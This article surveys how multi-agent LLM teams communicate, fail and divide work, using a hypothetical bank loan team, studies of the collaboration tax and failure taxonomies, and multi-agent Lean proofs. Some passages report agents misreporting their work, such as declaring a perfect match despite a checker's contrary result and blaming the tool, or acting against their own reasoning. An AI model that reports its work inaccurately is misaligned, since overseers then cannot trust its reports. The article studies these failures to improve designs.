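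This may not be a defect in the protocols. Committees vote by email even though email has no rules for voting. A bank that owns all its agents can have a short program count the votes and attach any dissent to the file. The gap matters more when agents from several organisations decide together and each organisation defines a vote differently. A2A allows extensions that could add such rules, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one.

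The low scores for referral to people also depend on a strict definition. MCP servers can ask a person for input, and an A2A task can pause to wait for it. Kang and Diponegoro do not count these features because the protocols do not define when a decision must go to a person. The bank's lending rules already require this when a legal dispute is unresolved, and it is hard to see how a general protocol could define such conditions for every business.

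### Free language or fixed formats

Much of the difficulty comes from choosing between ordinary language and fixed formats. Ordinary language is more flexible but harder to check. The same choice affected the word "apparently" in the bakery's file.

The bank could require valuers to fill in two fields, an amount in dollars and a basis chosen from "auction within 30 days" and "private sale within six months". This would remove the ambiguity that both agents missed. But if builders had to take down a wall to get the oven out, at a cost of $50,000, the valuer would have no way to report this, and the message would still pass every check. A compulsory field can also lead a model to invent a number when it has no estimate, so the format needs an "unknown" option.

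Most modern protocols combine fixed formats with free text. MCP and A2A use fixed formats for addresses, task numbers and errors, and allow free text inside messages. Smith's 1980 design was similar. Announcements used a common language that every computer could read, but a manager and its contractor could switch to private shorthand, marked with a special character.

A message that combines fields with a free-text note would suit the loan team well. Fields for the amount, basis, source and date would let a program reject an incomplete valuation, and the note could mention the wall. The designers would have to ensure that agents pass on the note with the amount, because a later agent may copy only the fields.

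### Letting agents negotiate the format

In 2024 Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed Agora, in which agents write rare requests to each other in ordinary language. When a type of request becomes frequent, they agree on a written format, so that ordinary code can handle the messages without calling a language model. According to Yuan and colleagues, if a message doesn't fit the format, the receiver returns an error that explains the problem, and the sender corrects the message or the two agents negotiate again.

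Whether this saves money depends on the number of exchanges. If F is the one-off cost of agreeing on a format and writing the code, and c is the cost of each exchange, negotiation pays off when:

n > F / (c_free − c_fixed)

Suppose a valuation request costs 2 cents in ordinary language and 0.1 cents in a fixed format, and setting up the format costs 50 cents. The format pays for itself by the 27th request. If one request in ten doesn't fit the format and has to be sent in ordinary language, it pays for itself by the 30th. If the agents have to renegotiate the format every 20 requests, it never pays for itself.

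Negotiated formats can turn into dialects, as KQML did. Ten banks and 20 valuers could end up with as many as 200 formats, one for each pair. Agents can limit this by publishing their formats for others to adopt. Singh argued that dialects are useful as long as everyone can look up exactly how they differ.

Agents can also agree on a format but interpret it differently. Two models can settle on a field called "resale value" without discussing how quickly the item would sell. The code would then repeat the misunderstanding in every message without a model reading the text. Yuan and colleagues' high rating of Agora shows that its design addresses meaning, but not that agents using it understand each other better.

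A proposed format also raises a security concern, because it is text from an outside party that an agent may turn into working code. The bank could let its agents draft formats with the valuer but require a person to approve each one before any code uses it. That person should test the format on a few old valuations, including one where the oven was difficult to remove.

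## Why agents fail to combine what they know

Agents that agree on the meaning of every word can still fail to combine their facts. Suppose the document agent finds in the bank statements that the bakery pays $24,000 a year in rent, while the research agent finds that the lease ends in June and that rents on the street have risen by 40%. The document agent reports that spare cash of $21,000 covers the $15,000 repayments 1.4 times. The research agent reports a well-reviewed business whose lease is due for renewal. Both reports are accurate, and the team approves the loan. But if the bakery's rent also rises by 40%, it will pay $9,600 more a year, and its spare cash will fall to $11,400, which doesn't cover the repayments.

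The agents lacked common ground, the facts and meanings that all parties to an exchange share and know they share. The document agent did not know that the rent was about to change, and the research agent did not know how much rent the bakery paid. In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build common ground, a process they called grounding. One person presents something, and the other shows they have understood it before the two move on.

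*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three requirements for sharing information. The message has to preserve the information the group needs, the sender has to select the relevant facts, and the receiver has to use them correctly. The figure "1.4 times" fails the first requirement, because nobody can work out the rent from it. Reporting a probability of default would not have helped either. Each agent would have given a low one, and the average of two low probabilities is also low, even when the combined facts show a danger.

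Psychologists test this with hidden-profile tasks, in which group members share some facts and each also has at least one that nobody else has. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) used a task in which four agents chose among three possible locations. All four had the same seven facts, and each also had one critical fact that the others lacked. On tasks like this, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion when the facts were divided, and 60.4% of the time when they had all the facts. The difference shows that the tasks require the divided facts, but it doesn't measure how well people combine them in discussion. GPT-4.1 agents were highly accurate with all the facts but failed when the facts were divided.

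### Measuring the collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much models lose when they have to share information through conversation:

tax = s_solo − s_pair

Here s_solo is the average score of one agent that has all the facts, and s_pair is the average score of two copies of the same model that have half the facts each. Scores run from 0 to 1. If one agent scores 0.90 and the pair scores 0.63, the tax is 0.27, or 30% of the solo score. The solo agent could revise its answer once. The pair exchanged messages until one agent submitted an answer or they reached 50 exchanges.

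The researchers tested 11 models from seven companies on 32 puzzles, with 50 runs for each combination. Every puzzle required facts from both halves of the information. In spatial puzzles, such as mazes, each agent saw part of a map. In relational puzzles, each held some of the links in a network, such as a family tree. Constraint puzzles included scheduling meetings, where each agent knew the availability of half the participants.

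| Type of puzzle | One agent, all facts merged | One agent, two separate halves | Two agents, half each | Average share of solo score lost by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

An agent that received the two halves separately and had to merge them scored almost as well as one that received them already merged. Merging therefore accounts for only 14% to 20% of the tax. The other 80% to 86% arises when two agents have to merge the halves through messages.

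All 11 models' performance dropped most on spatial puzzles and least on constraint puzzles. One reason may be that a single wrong step makes the rest of a path wrong. Spatial puzzles were also harder for a single agent, so they are a less clean test of coordination.

The weakest models lost about half their solo score, while GPT-5 lost about 6% (from 0.994 to 0.932) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 8% (from 0.945 to 0.869). On constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than one agent. Sun and colleagues report that the loss shrinks with capability without exception, but their chart ranks the models by the size of the loss, so it would show an unbroken decline whether or not capability mattered. The difference between the weakest and strongest models is still large.

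### Four stages at which a conversation can fail

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a model describe 700 failures. They sorted the descriptions into 16 themes and then into four stages, which they call grounding, querying, integration and re-derivation.

Grounding, in their narrower sense, means that every claim comes from something one of the agents was given. It would fail if the research agent wrote that the bakery pays "about $1,200 a month" in rent without having seen the accounts, and the document agent then used that figure. In one of the real conversations, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its own map and listed walls that did not exist. The pair then planned a route around them.

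Querying means asking the partner for a specific fact. Suppose the document agent sees that monthly payments to "LH Holdings" stopped in March and assumes the bakery has paid off a debt. The research agent knows that LH Holdings is the landlord, but the document agent never asks it who LH Holdings is.

Integration means writing down the facts from both sides together before deciding. The agents could mention the $24,000 rent in one message and the 40% increase in another, then approve the loan without connecting the two.

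Re-derivation means the receiving agent works out the result again before accepting it. Suppose the document agent does combine the facts but subtracts only one month's increase, $800, and reports that spare cash still covers the repayments 1.35 times. The risk agent replies "agreed" without redoing the calculation.

A model then labelled which stages each conversation had completed. Four experts checked 100 conversations, and their majority view mostly matched the model's labels, though less closely for re-derivation. About 67% of failed conversations lacked at least two stages, and 13% failed despite completing all four. The stages overlap a good deal, and integration, for example, was never the only one missing.

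Other experiments show similar behaviour. In *PARLEY* (2026), a checking tool reported that two agents' grids still differed in one place, but the agents declared a perfect match and blamed the tool. In *CollabSim* (2026), a guide running on Llama 4 directed its partner to a "stone wall" without checking whether the partner could identify it. In another *CollabSim* task, agents that had read theories of collaboration sometimes treated them as advice to be polite, and agreed early instead of asking what the others knew.

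### Better instructions and stronger partners

Sun and colleagues tested a remedy that only added four instructions. Agents had to cite the source of every figure, ask a specific question in their second message, list the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute their partner's result before the conversation ended. Together, the instructions recovered 38% of the tax, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

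| Instructions given | Share of tax recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% |
| All except citing sources | 28% |
| All except asking a question | 18% |
| All except listing the combined facts | 36% |
| All except recomputing | 10% |

Only leaving out recomputation had an effect clearly larger than the margins of error. Leaving out the list of combined facts made almost no difference, even though failure to integrate facts had been the best predictor of a large tax. This may be because recomputing an answer already requires an agent to combine the facts.

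The size of the improvement is uncertain. The pairs' average score rose by 0.079 in the main results, but by only 0.037 in an appendix, from 0.402 to 0.439 over 31 puzzles. Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference. The starting score of 0.402 is well below the average of about 0.62 for pairs of all 11 models, so the test probably used weaker models, and stronger ones may gain less.

The researchers also paired GPT-4.1 nano with three stronger models. The middle column gives the range for the two speaking orders.

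| Stronger model | Two copies of stronger model | Stronger model with GPT-4.1 nano | Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706–0.756 | 0.352 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731–0.732 | 0.352 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.718–0.728 | 0.352 |

Every mixed pair did worse than two copies of the stronger model, but better than the midpoint between the scores of the two matched pairs, which ranges from 0.58 to 0.64. A bank with two weak agents could therefore gain a lot by upgrading one of them. However, this evidence comes from a single weak model and from puzzles in which one capable agent can collect all the facts and then do the rest alone.

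### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Longer tasks can fail in other ways. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks for building agent teams. Human experts read about 150 traces and described the failures without a fixed list of categories. They then grouped their descriptions and refined the definitions until independent annotators agreed well, with a score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model checked against the experts' labels then annotated all 1,642 traces.

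The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three classes. The shares are percentages of all the failures recorded.

| Class | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Agent steps outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Agent repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Agent loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Agent does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
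| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Conversation restarts for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Agent does not ask about something unclear | 6.8% |
| | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Agent withholds information another needs | 0.8% |
| | Agent ignores another's input | 1.9% |
| | Agent's action contradicts its reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking the result (24%) | Agents stop too early | 6.2% |
| | Agents check little or nothing | 8.2% |
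| | Agents check but miss the error | 9.1% |

The failure to combine facts about the bakery's rent could fall under several of these modes. Withholding information seems rare, at 0.8%, but an annotator can easily miss a fact that no agent mentioned. The class names also suggest causes that we cannot confirm from the traces. An agent may ignore a requirement because the designer stated it badly or because the model follows instructions poorly, yet both cases count as system design. An agent working alone can also act against its own reasoning.

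Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the systems, AG2 and ChatDev. AG2 is a general framework, which they used for mathematics problems. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. In separate tests, the researchers rewrote the agents' instructions and changed how the agents worked together. In ChatDev, for example, the new structure sent work back for further review until an agent confirmed that it was ready.

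| System and test | Original | Better instructions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, whole programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short functions | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The largest improvement was on whole programs, yet ChatDev still failed on most of them. The percentages also match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the gain may be five programs. Since the models stayed the same, these repairs show that organisation matters, but not that better organisation would fix most failures.

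### Agreeing too early

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed multi-round debates, mostly between open-weight models, and sorted the errors into a taxonomy of six broad classes. Their percentages are shares of debates, unlike those in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, and one debate can have several errors.

This study's main advantage is that it also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer. At least one error occurred in 91.2% of them, so finding an error in a failed debate does not show that the error caused the failure.

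| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover from a mistake | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, which suggests that how agents responded to mistakes mattered more than whether they made them. But a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover from a mistake, so this failure does little to explain the wrong answer. Early agreement is more informative, because agents can also agree early on the right answer.

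A similar problem affects *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy to newer models. Of the 14 failure modes, the one that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones was checking the result but missing the error. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. But this label already implies that an error got through.

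Pitre and colleagues also tracked how answers changed. Groups ended with the right answer only about a third of the time when most agents began with a wrong one, compared with about 91% of the time when most began with the right one. Agents in a correct minority were overruled more than twice as often as they changed the group's answer.

Giving agents a way to look up documents had the largest effect of any design change. On questions that required facts from several documents, it cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4%. Assigning explicit roles made no detectable difference. Some failures that look like poor conversation may therefore result from evidence that none of the agents had.

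### Keeping track of what others know

To ask the right question, an agent needs some idea of what its partner knows. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people know, believe and intend. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites experiments in which models correctly answered over 80% of questions about a shared situation but under 40% of those about a partner's knowledge. Even models that can state what a partner believes may fail to act on it.

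Ishfaq and Melo looked for this weakness in Cemri and colleagues' traces. In one trace, an agent controlling a Spotify account needed an access token, but the supervising agent gave it passwords. Ishfaq and Melo turned such cases into test questions if the trace showed what another agent knew, that the acting agent had failed to take this into account, and what it should have done instead. The question also had to have a reasonably clear answer.

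Only 39 of the 242 traces they examined met these conditions, though all 242 contained misalignment between agents. They had excluded another 258 in which one agent mostly just ran code for the other. Poor tracking of others' knowledge may explain more than 16% of failures, because many of the rejected traces were too confused to interpret. In traces from MetaGPT, another simulated software company, 28 of 53 qualified with GPT-4o agents and none of 86 with CodeLlama agents. Many of the CodeLlama agents repeated their instructions or got stuck in loops, so a more specific failure would have been hard to see.

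The pair also trained a small model on the 39 questions to see whether practice would help. The training changed the model so little that it gave the same answers as before to all 28 test questions. Whether agents can learn to track one another's knowledge from such failures remains untested.

### Weak models or poor organisation?

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not be enough, because even organisations of capable people fail when they are badly structured. Their repairs give this some support. Sun and colleagues' control gives stronger support, because the same models that failed in pairs could usually solve the puzzles when one agent had both halves.

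Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a few added instructions could not have fixed a weakness in reasoning. That doesn't follow, since telling a model to check its work can also improve its reasoning. Nor does solving a task alone prove that a model can collaborate. It may still be bad at noticing what another agent needs to know, which would be a weakness of the model even if better organisation could compensate for it.

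The strongest evidence for the weak-model explanation is that the tax fell from about half the solo score with the weakest models to 6% with GPT-5, while the rules of the conversation stayed the same. Changing the instructions made less difference. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) found both kinds of problem in its tests, where agents exchanged too little information and also reasoned and calculated poorly.

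But each agent in the puzzles was told that a partner had the other half of the facts. Neither of the bakery's agents had reason to think that its information was incomplete. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) tested this harder situation in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. They studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents had private files and could look up the other agents in a directory.

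Agents often contacted no other agents. Whether they contacted any depended mainly on whether the task named documents that another agent held. In one legal case, the lead agent's final report listed an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent had it and the lead agent had never asked for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against its source, though agents sometimes reran calculations.

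The study reports which failures occurred but not how often, and automated tools did much of the labelling. Rechecking every claim would also defeat the purpose of dividing the work. Still, the results make it unlikely that stronger models alone will solve the problem, at least when nothing in the task prompts an agent to ask. Checks did happen when the surrounding software enforced them, for example by rejecting a result that differed from another agent's. The bank's program could likewise hold back every approval until the document and research agents had each read the other's report and listed any fact of their own that changed its meaning. The document agent would then have read about the lease while it still had the rent in its context.

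## Dividing the work and deciding how many agents to use

The bank split the bakery's file between agents, so one had the rent figures and another had the news about the lease. A single agent with the whole file would at least have had both facts in its context. Every split risks separating related facts, so the bank needs to know which jobs gain enough from splitting to justify that risk, and how many agents to use.

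### What makes a job divisible

A job divides most easily when each agent can finish its part without knowing what the others decided. The blogger harryfloyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, treats this as the deciding test. Several agents can share a text too long for one because what one agent finds does not restrict what another may find. Ten agents could look for missed payments in the bakery's forty pages of bank statements, taking four pages each. They could not split up the choice of loan size and interest rate this way, because a higher rate lowers the amount the bakery can afford to borrow.

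Parts that depend on one another can still go to different agents if everyone knows beforehand exactly what will pass between them. Engineers call such an agreement an interface, and it helps only if it doesn't change while the agents work. The risk agent expects one figure, the cash left after costs, and the document agent can calculate it however it likes. The lease made this interface inadequate, because once the rent was likely to rise, the risk agent also needed to know how much of the costs was rent.

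The results should also be easier to check than to produce. A program can quickly add up twelve monthly totals and compare the sum with the reported revenue. But checking that a business is "sound" takes about as much work as the original research, so an orchestrator that checks this properly ends up repeating the job.

### A worked example of team size

Suppose a job takes one agent 60 units of time and divides perfectly, and each pair of agents that communicate adds one unit. If all n agents communicate with one another, the total time is:

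T(n) = 60/n + n(n − 1)/2

In a hub, one of the n agents exchanges messages with each of the others, so there are only n − 1 links:

T(n) = 60/n + (n − 1)

The last column of the table is for a hub where one agent has to do half the job, so the time is 30 + 30/n + (n − 1).

| Agents | Everyone linked | Hub | Hub, half the job indivisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 31 | 31 | 46 |
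| 4 | 21 | 18 | 40.5 |
| 6 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 14.5 | 40.75 |
| 12 | 71 | 16 | 43.5 |

A fully linked team is fastest with four agents, taking 21 units of time, and a team with a hub is fastest with eight, taking 14.5. Twelve fully linked agents take longer than one agent alone. The best team size grows with the job, but more slowly. For a job of 600 units, it is nine agents if the team is fully linked and 24 or 25 if it has a hub. If half of the original job can't be divided, the best size is five or six agents, which saves only a third of the time one agent would take.

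The formulas assume that conversations happen one at a time. Eight fully linked agents could instead hold their 28 conversations in seven rounds of four, and would then finish as quickly as the hub. They would still need 28 conversations instead of seven, so the fastest team may not be the cheapest to run.

### When a team did better than one agent

To measure the effect of coordination, Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams in the revised version of their study. Their 260 configurations cover six sets of tasks and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agent and the teams had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, so the members of a team had to share the budget that one agent could use alone. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with a team.

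| Task | One agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
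| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%, but individual gains and losses were far larger. How easily the work could be divided explains the two extremes well. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another a company's filings and a third its operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third had anything useful to do. The messages between them used up budget that the task needed.

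### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to their results. It suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In the model, the benefit of a larger team is roughly proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit of using a team reaches zero at P = 0.17, a success rate of about 45%. The proposed explanation is that a capable agent leaves few failures for a team to correct, while the overhead of coordination remains.

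The threshold correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set (94%) on the software and command-line tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of the study.

Even as a practical rule, it needs care. The figure of 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the position of the threshold is uncertain. The other figure, −0.236, was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all 260 results coming from only six sets of tasks. The finding that held up best was that single agents' scores predict teams' scores, which may only mean that some tasks are easier for both. The table also shows exceptions to the rule. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single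 agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and independent teams did much worse than a single agent on web research, where it succeeded only 31.8% of the time.

The statistical model explained 37.3% of the variation in success rates on results not used to fit it (R² = 0.373). Some of the remaining variation is probably chance, since the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Some may come from prompts, which the researchers did not adapt to each language model. A simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

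The full model did better at choosing between topologies. It picked the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it had been fitted to results from the same kinds of task, and it predicted success rates poorly for other kinds, which would include loan review.

### What error amplification measures

In the study's best-known figures, errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones, where an orchestrator checked the agents' work. They grew 7.8 times in decentralised teams and 5.1 times in hybrid ones. Single agents already failed about half the time, so no team could have failed much more than twice as often. The 17.2 figure therefore does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

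The 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents wrote. The differences in failure rate are far smaller. In the paper's summary figures, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, independent teams 63.0% (1.18 times as often) and centralised teams 53.7% (1.01 times). The estimate of extra work also did not independently predict success once the statistical model included the other factors.

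Counts of particular errors are better evidence for central checking. Single agents left out something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised ones. The contradiction rate was also lower in centralised teams, at 9.1% against 16.8% in independent ones. Misunderstandings and conflicts over tasks were more common in hybrid teams, which have direct links between agents as well as a hub. They affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised ones.

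The comparison is a little unfair to independent agents because their aggregator didn't take a vote, and a simple vote might have removed some of the same errors without an orchestrator. The results still suggest adding a step to the loan team, whose orchestrator is a short program that only forwards reports, to compare each summary with its source documents.

### Better coordination or better information?

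A team can also beat a single agent because it has more information. If the bank compares its four agents with one agent that cannot search the web, the result will mostly show the value of web search. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue that most published comparisons have this flaw, because the teams had more tools, more retrieved text or longer transcripts than the agents they beat.

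They propose treating coordination, roughly the topology plus the orchestration policy, as a separate layer that a researcher can change while keeping the model and its information the same. They tested five ways of coordinating agents on 100 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 without web search, and the answers became known only after the model's training data ended.

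Forecasts suit this test because they allow a more detailed score than right or wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It has three components:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. A risk agent that gave every borrower a 10% chance of default would be perfectly calibrated if 10% defaulted, but its resolution would be zero, so the bank could not use it to choose between applicants.

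Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted how each arrangement would affect calibration and resolution, and three of their five predictions held. Two arrangements gave the best combinations of accuracy and cost, but no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect of coordination with information held equal was too small to establish with 100 questions. A bank testing its own designs would need many more than 100 past applications.

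### Software teams

Programming is harder to divide than it seems, because the parts of a project, such as a website's pages, databases and tests, depend heavily on one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the size of a software team from one agent to 32. The title refers to a book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a software project can slow it down. The agents, running on a Kimi model, built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. As the team grew, the number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose.

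The average number of tokens per agent does not show that eight agents is the ideal team size, because the average can fall while the total rises. If four agents use 10,000 tokens each and eight use 8,000 each, the total rises from 40,000 to 64,000. In the experiment, the total rose with every increase in team size, so one agent was best when judged only by total tokens. The experiment did not measure whether larger teams built better software or finished sooner. The worked example also has eight agents, but this is a coincidence.

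The same researchers then built a hub in which a coordinator assigned tasks to specialists and limited direct contact between them. Over five web applications, it completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, the simulated software company. It also used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so the improvement may come from extra work as much as from better organisation. The hub did only slightly better than Claude Code, their single-agent comparison, completing 85.7% against 82.0%. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the hub took 34% longer.

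### What the extra tokens buy

In Kim and colleagues' study, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token as centralised teams and five times as many as hybrid ones. Since success rates were similar, the teams must have used several times as many tokens, despite equal reasoning budgets. Those budgets may not have covered messages. If so, the teams used more compute to achieve their modest results than the phrase "equal compute" suggests.

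The researchers estimate from these figures that the number of turns grows with team size to the power of 1.724, so doubling a team roughly triples its turns. They conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents. That limit is not firm, because in a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. They also found that centralised teams benefited more from using strong models as workers than as the orchestrator.

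Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork may come from extra computation. A post by harryfloyd cites an Anthropic finding that token use explained about 80% of the variation in scores on a web-browsing test. The post also cites a study of Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models in which a single agent matched or beat a team on multi-step reasoning when both had the same number of tokens.

For a bank, tokens may be cheap compared with mistakes. If the team adds $3 to the cost of reviewing an application and a bad loan costs $20,000, the team pays for itself if it prevents one bad loan in about 6,700 applications. But the bank should also find out what one agent could achieve with the same $3, for instance by reviewing each file again from the beginning.

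### How the mathematical teams divided their work

Large teams of agents have completed some of the longest proofs in mathematics, even though these results make teams of more than a few agents look unpromising. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that they took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. They used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. At $10 per million, for example, those output tokens would cost $60,000.

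The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University group DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform as a single tree of statements linked by proofs.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain that when agents edit shared files, their changes interfere with one another, and a change to one file forces the computer to recheck everything that depends on it. Earlier teams put all changes through a single queue, which became the bottleneck. Prove2Me instead stores every theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can change a statement after publication.

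Suppose theorem T follows from two simpler statements, A and B. One agent writes a proof of T that assumes A and B, while two others work on proving A and B. None of them has to read the others' proofs. The platform accepts each proof if Lean confirms that it proves exactly the published statement. Once A and B have complete proofs, the platform marks T as proved too. If A is hard, an agent can break it into smaller statements the same way. The agents used the resulting map of statements to choose what to work on, and searched plain-language descriptions to find results they could reuse.

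This design meets all the conditions for a divisible job. The published statement is an interface that cannot change, the proofs behind it are independent, and a program can check them. The design also reduces how much long chains of reasoning limit parallel work. An agent can start on the last step of a proof as soon as somebody has written down what the earlier steps will establish, whereas in a sequential task like crafting in Minecraft, each step has to wait for the one before it.

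The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, was a larger job. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents translated its proof, originally about 15,000 pages, into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents began with a plan of 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) ("AI completes the largest proof in human history, and a mathematician bursts into tears") adds that the agents split the milestones into about 380 smaller tasks.

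A team led by Tsinghua University has proved four important theorems from the same classification with a system called FormaTheoria. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* ("AI writes nearly a million lines of code to take on the checking of a huge proof"), describes a mixed rule for merging, in which independent tasks run at the same time but changes that could affect the whole project are handled one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as running everything in sequence.

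More agents can evidently shorten such a project further. The later run with 1,000 agents, at least ten times as many as in the 11-day run, proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast. This comparison does not isolate the effect of team size, because the runs also differed in other ways. Small teams can also do useful work this way. In another Anthropic experiment, agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes using Prove2Me.

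### Does the proof checker explain the success?

Automatic proof checking must be part of the explanation. If two agents disagree about a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it regardless of conformity or a confident tone, and without that check nobody could trust 13 million lines that no person has read. But the failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem also used Lean, and those agents still lost track of the project, so the shared map and the fixed statements probably mattered as well. The evidence is not conclusive, because Prove2Me also made checking faster and earlier results easier to find.

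Lean also doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving. It will never accept a proof of a false lemma, but agents could waste days trying to write one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, reports that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before working on it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case would work. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof. Peer review was therefore still necessary, and it worked best when the reviewer redid the calculation.

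A correct proof can also establish a statement that doesn't mean what people intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of machine-written mathematics in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to their sources. Their remedy is to have people check the main theorem, its definitions and its milestones. The rest can be left to the agents, because a lemma with an unintended meaning does no harm if it is true and the main proof can use it.

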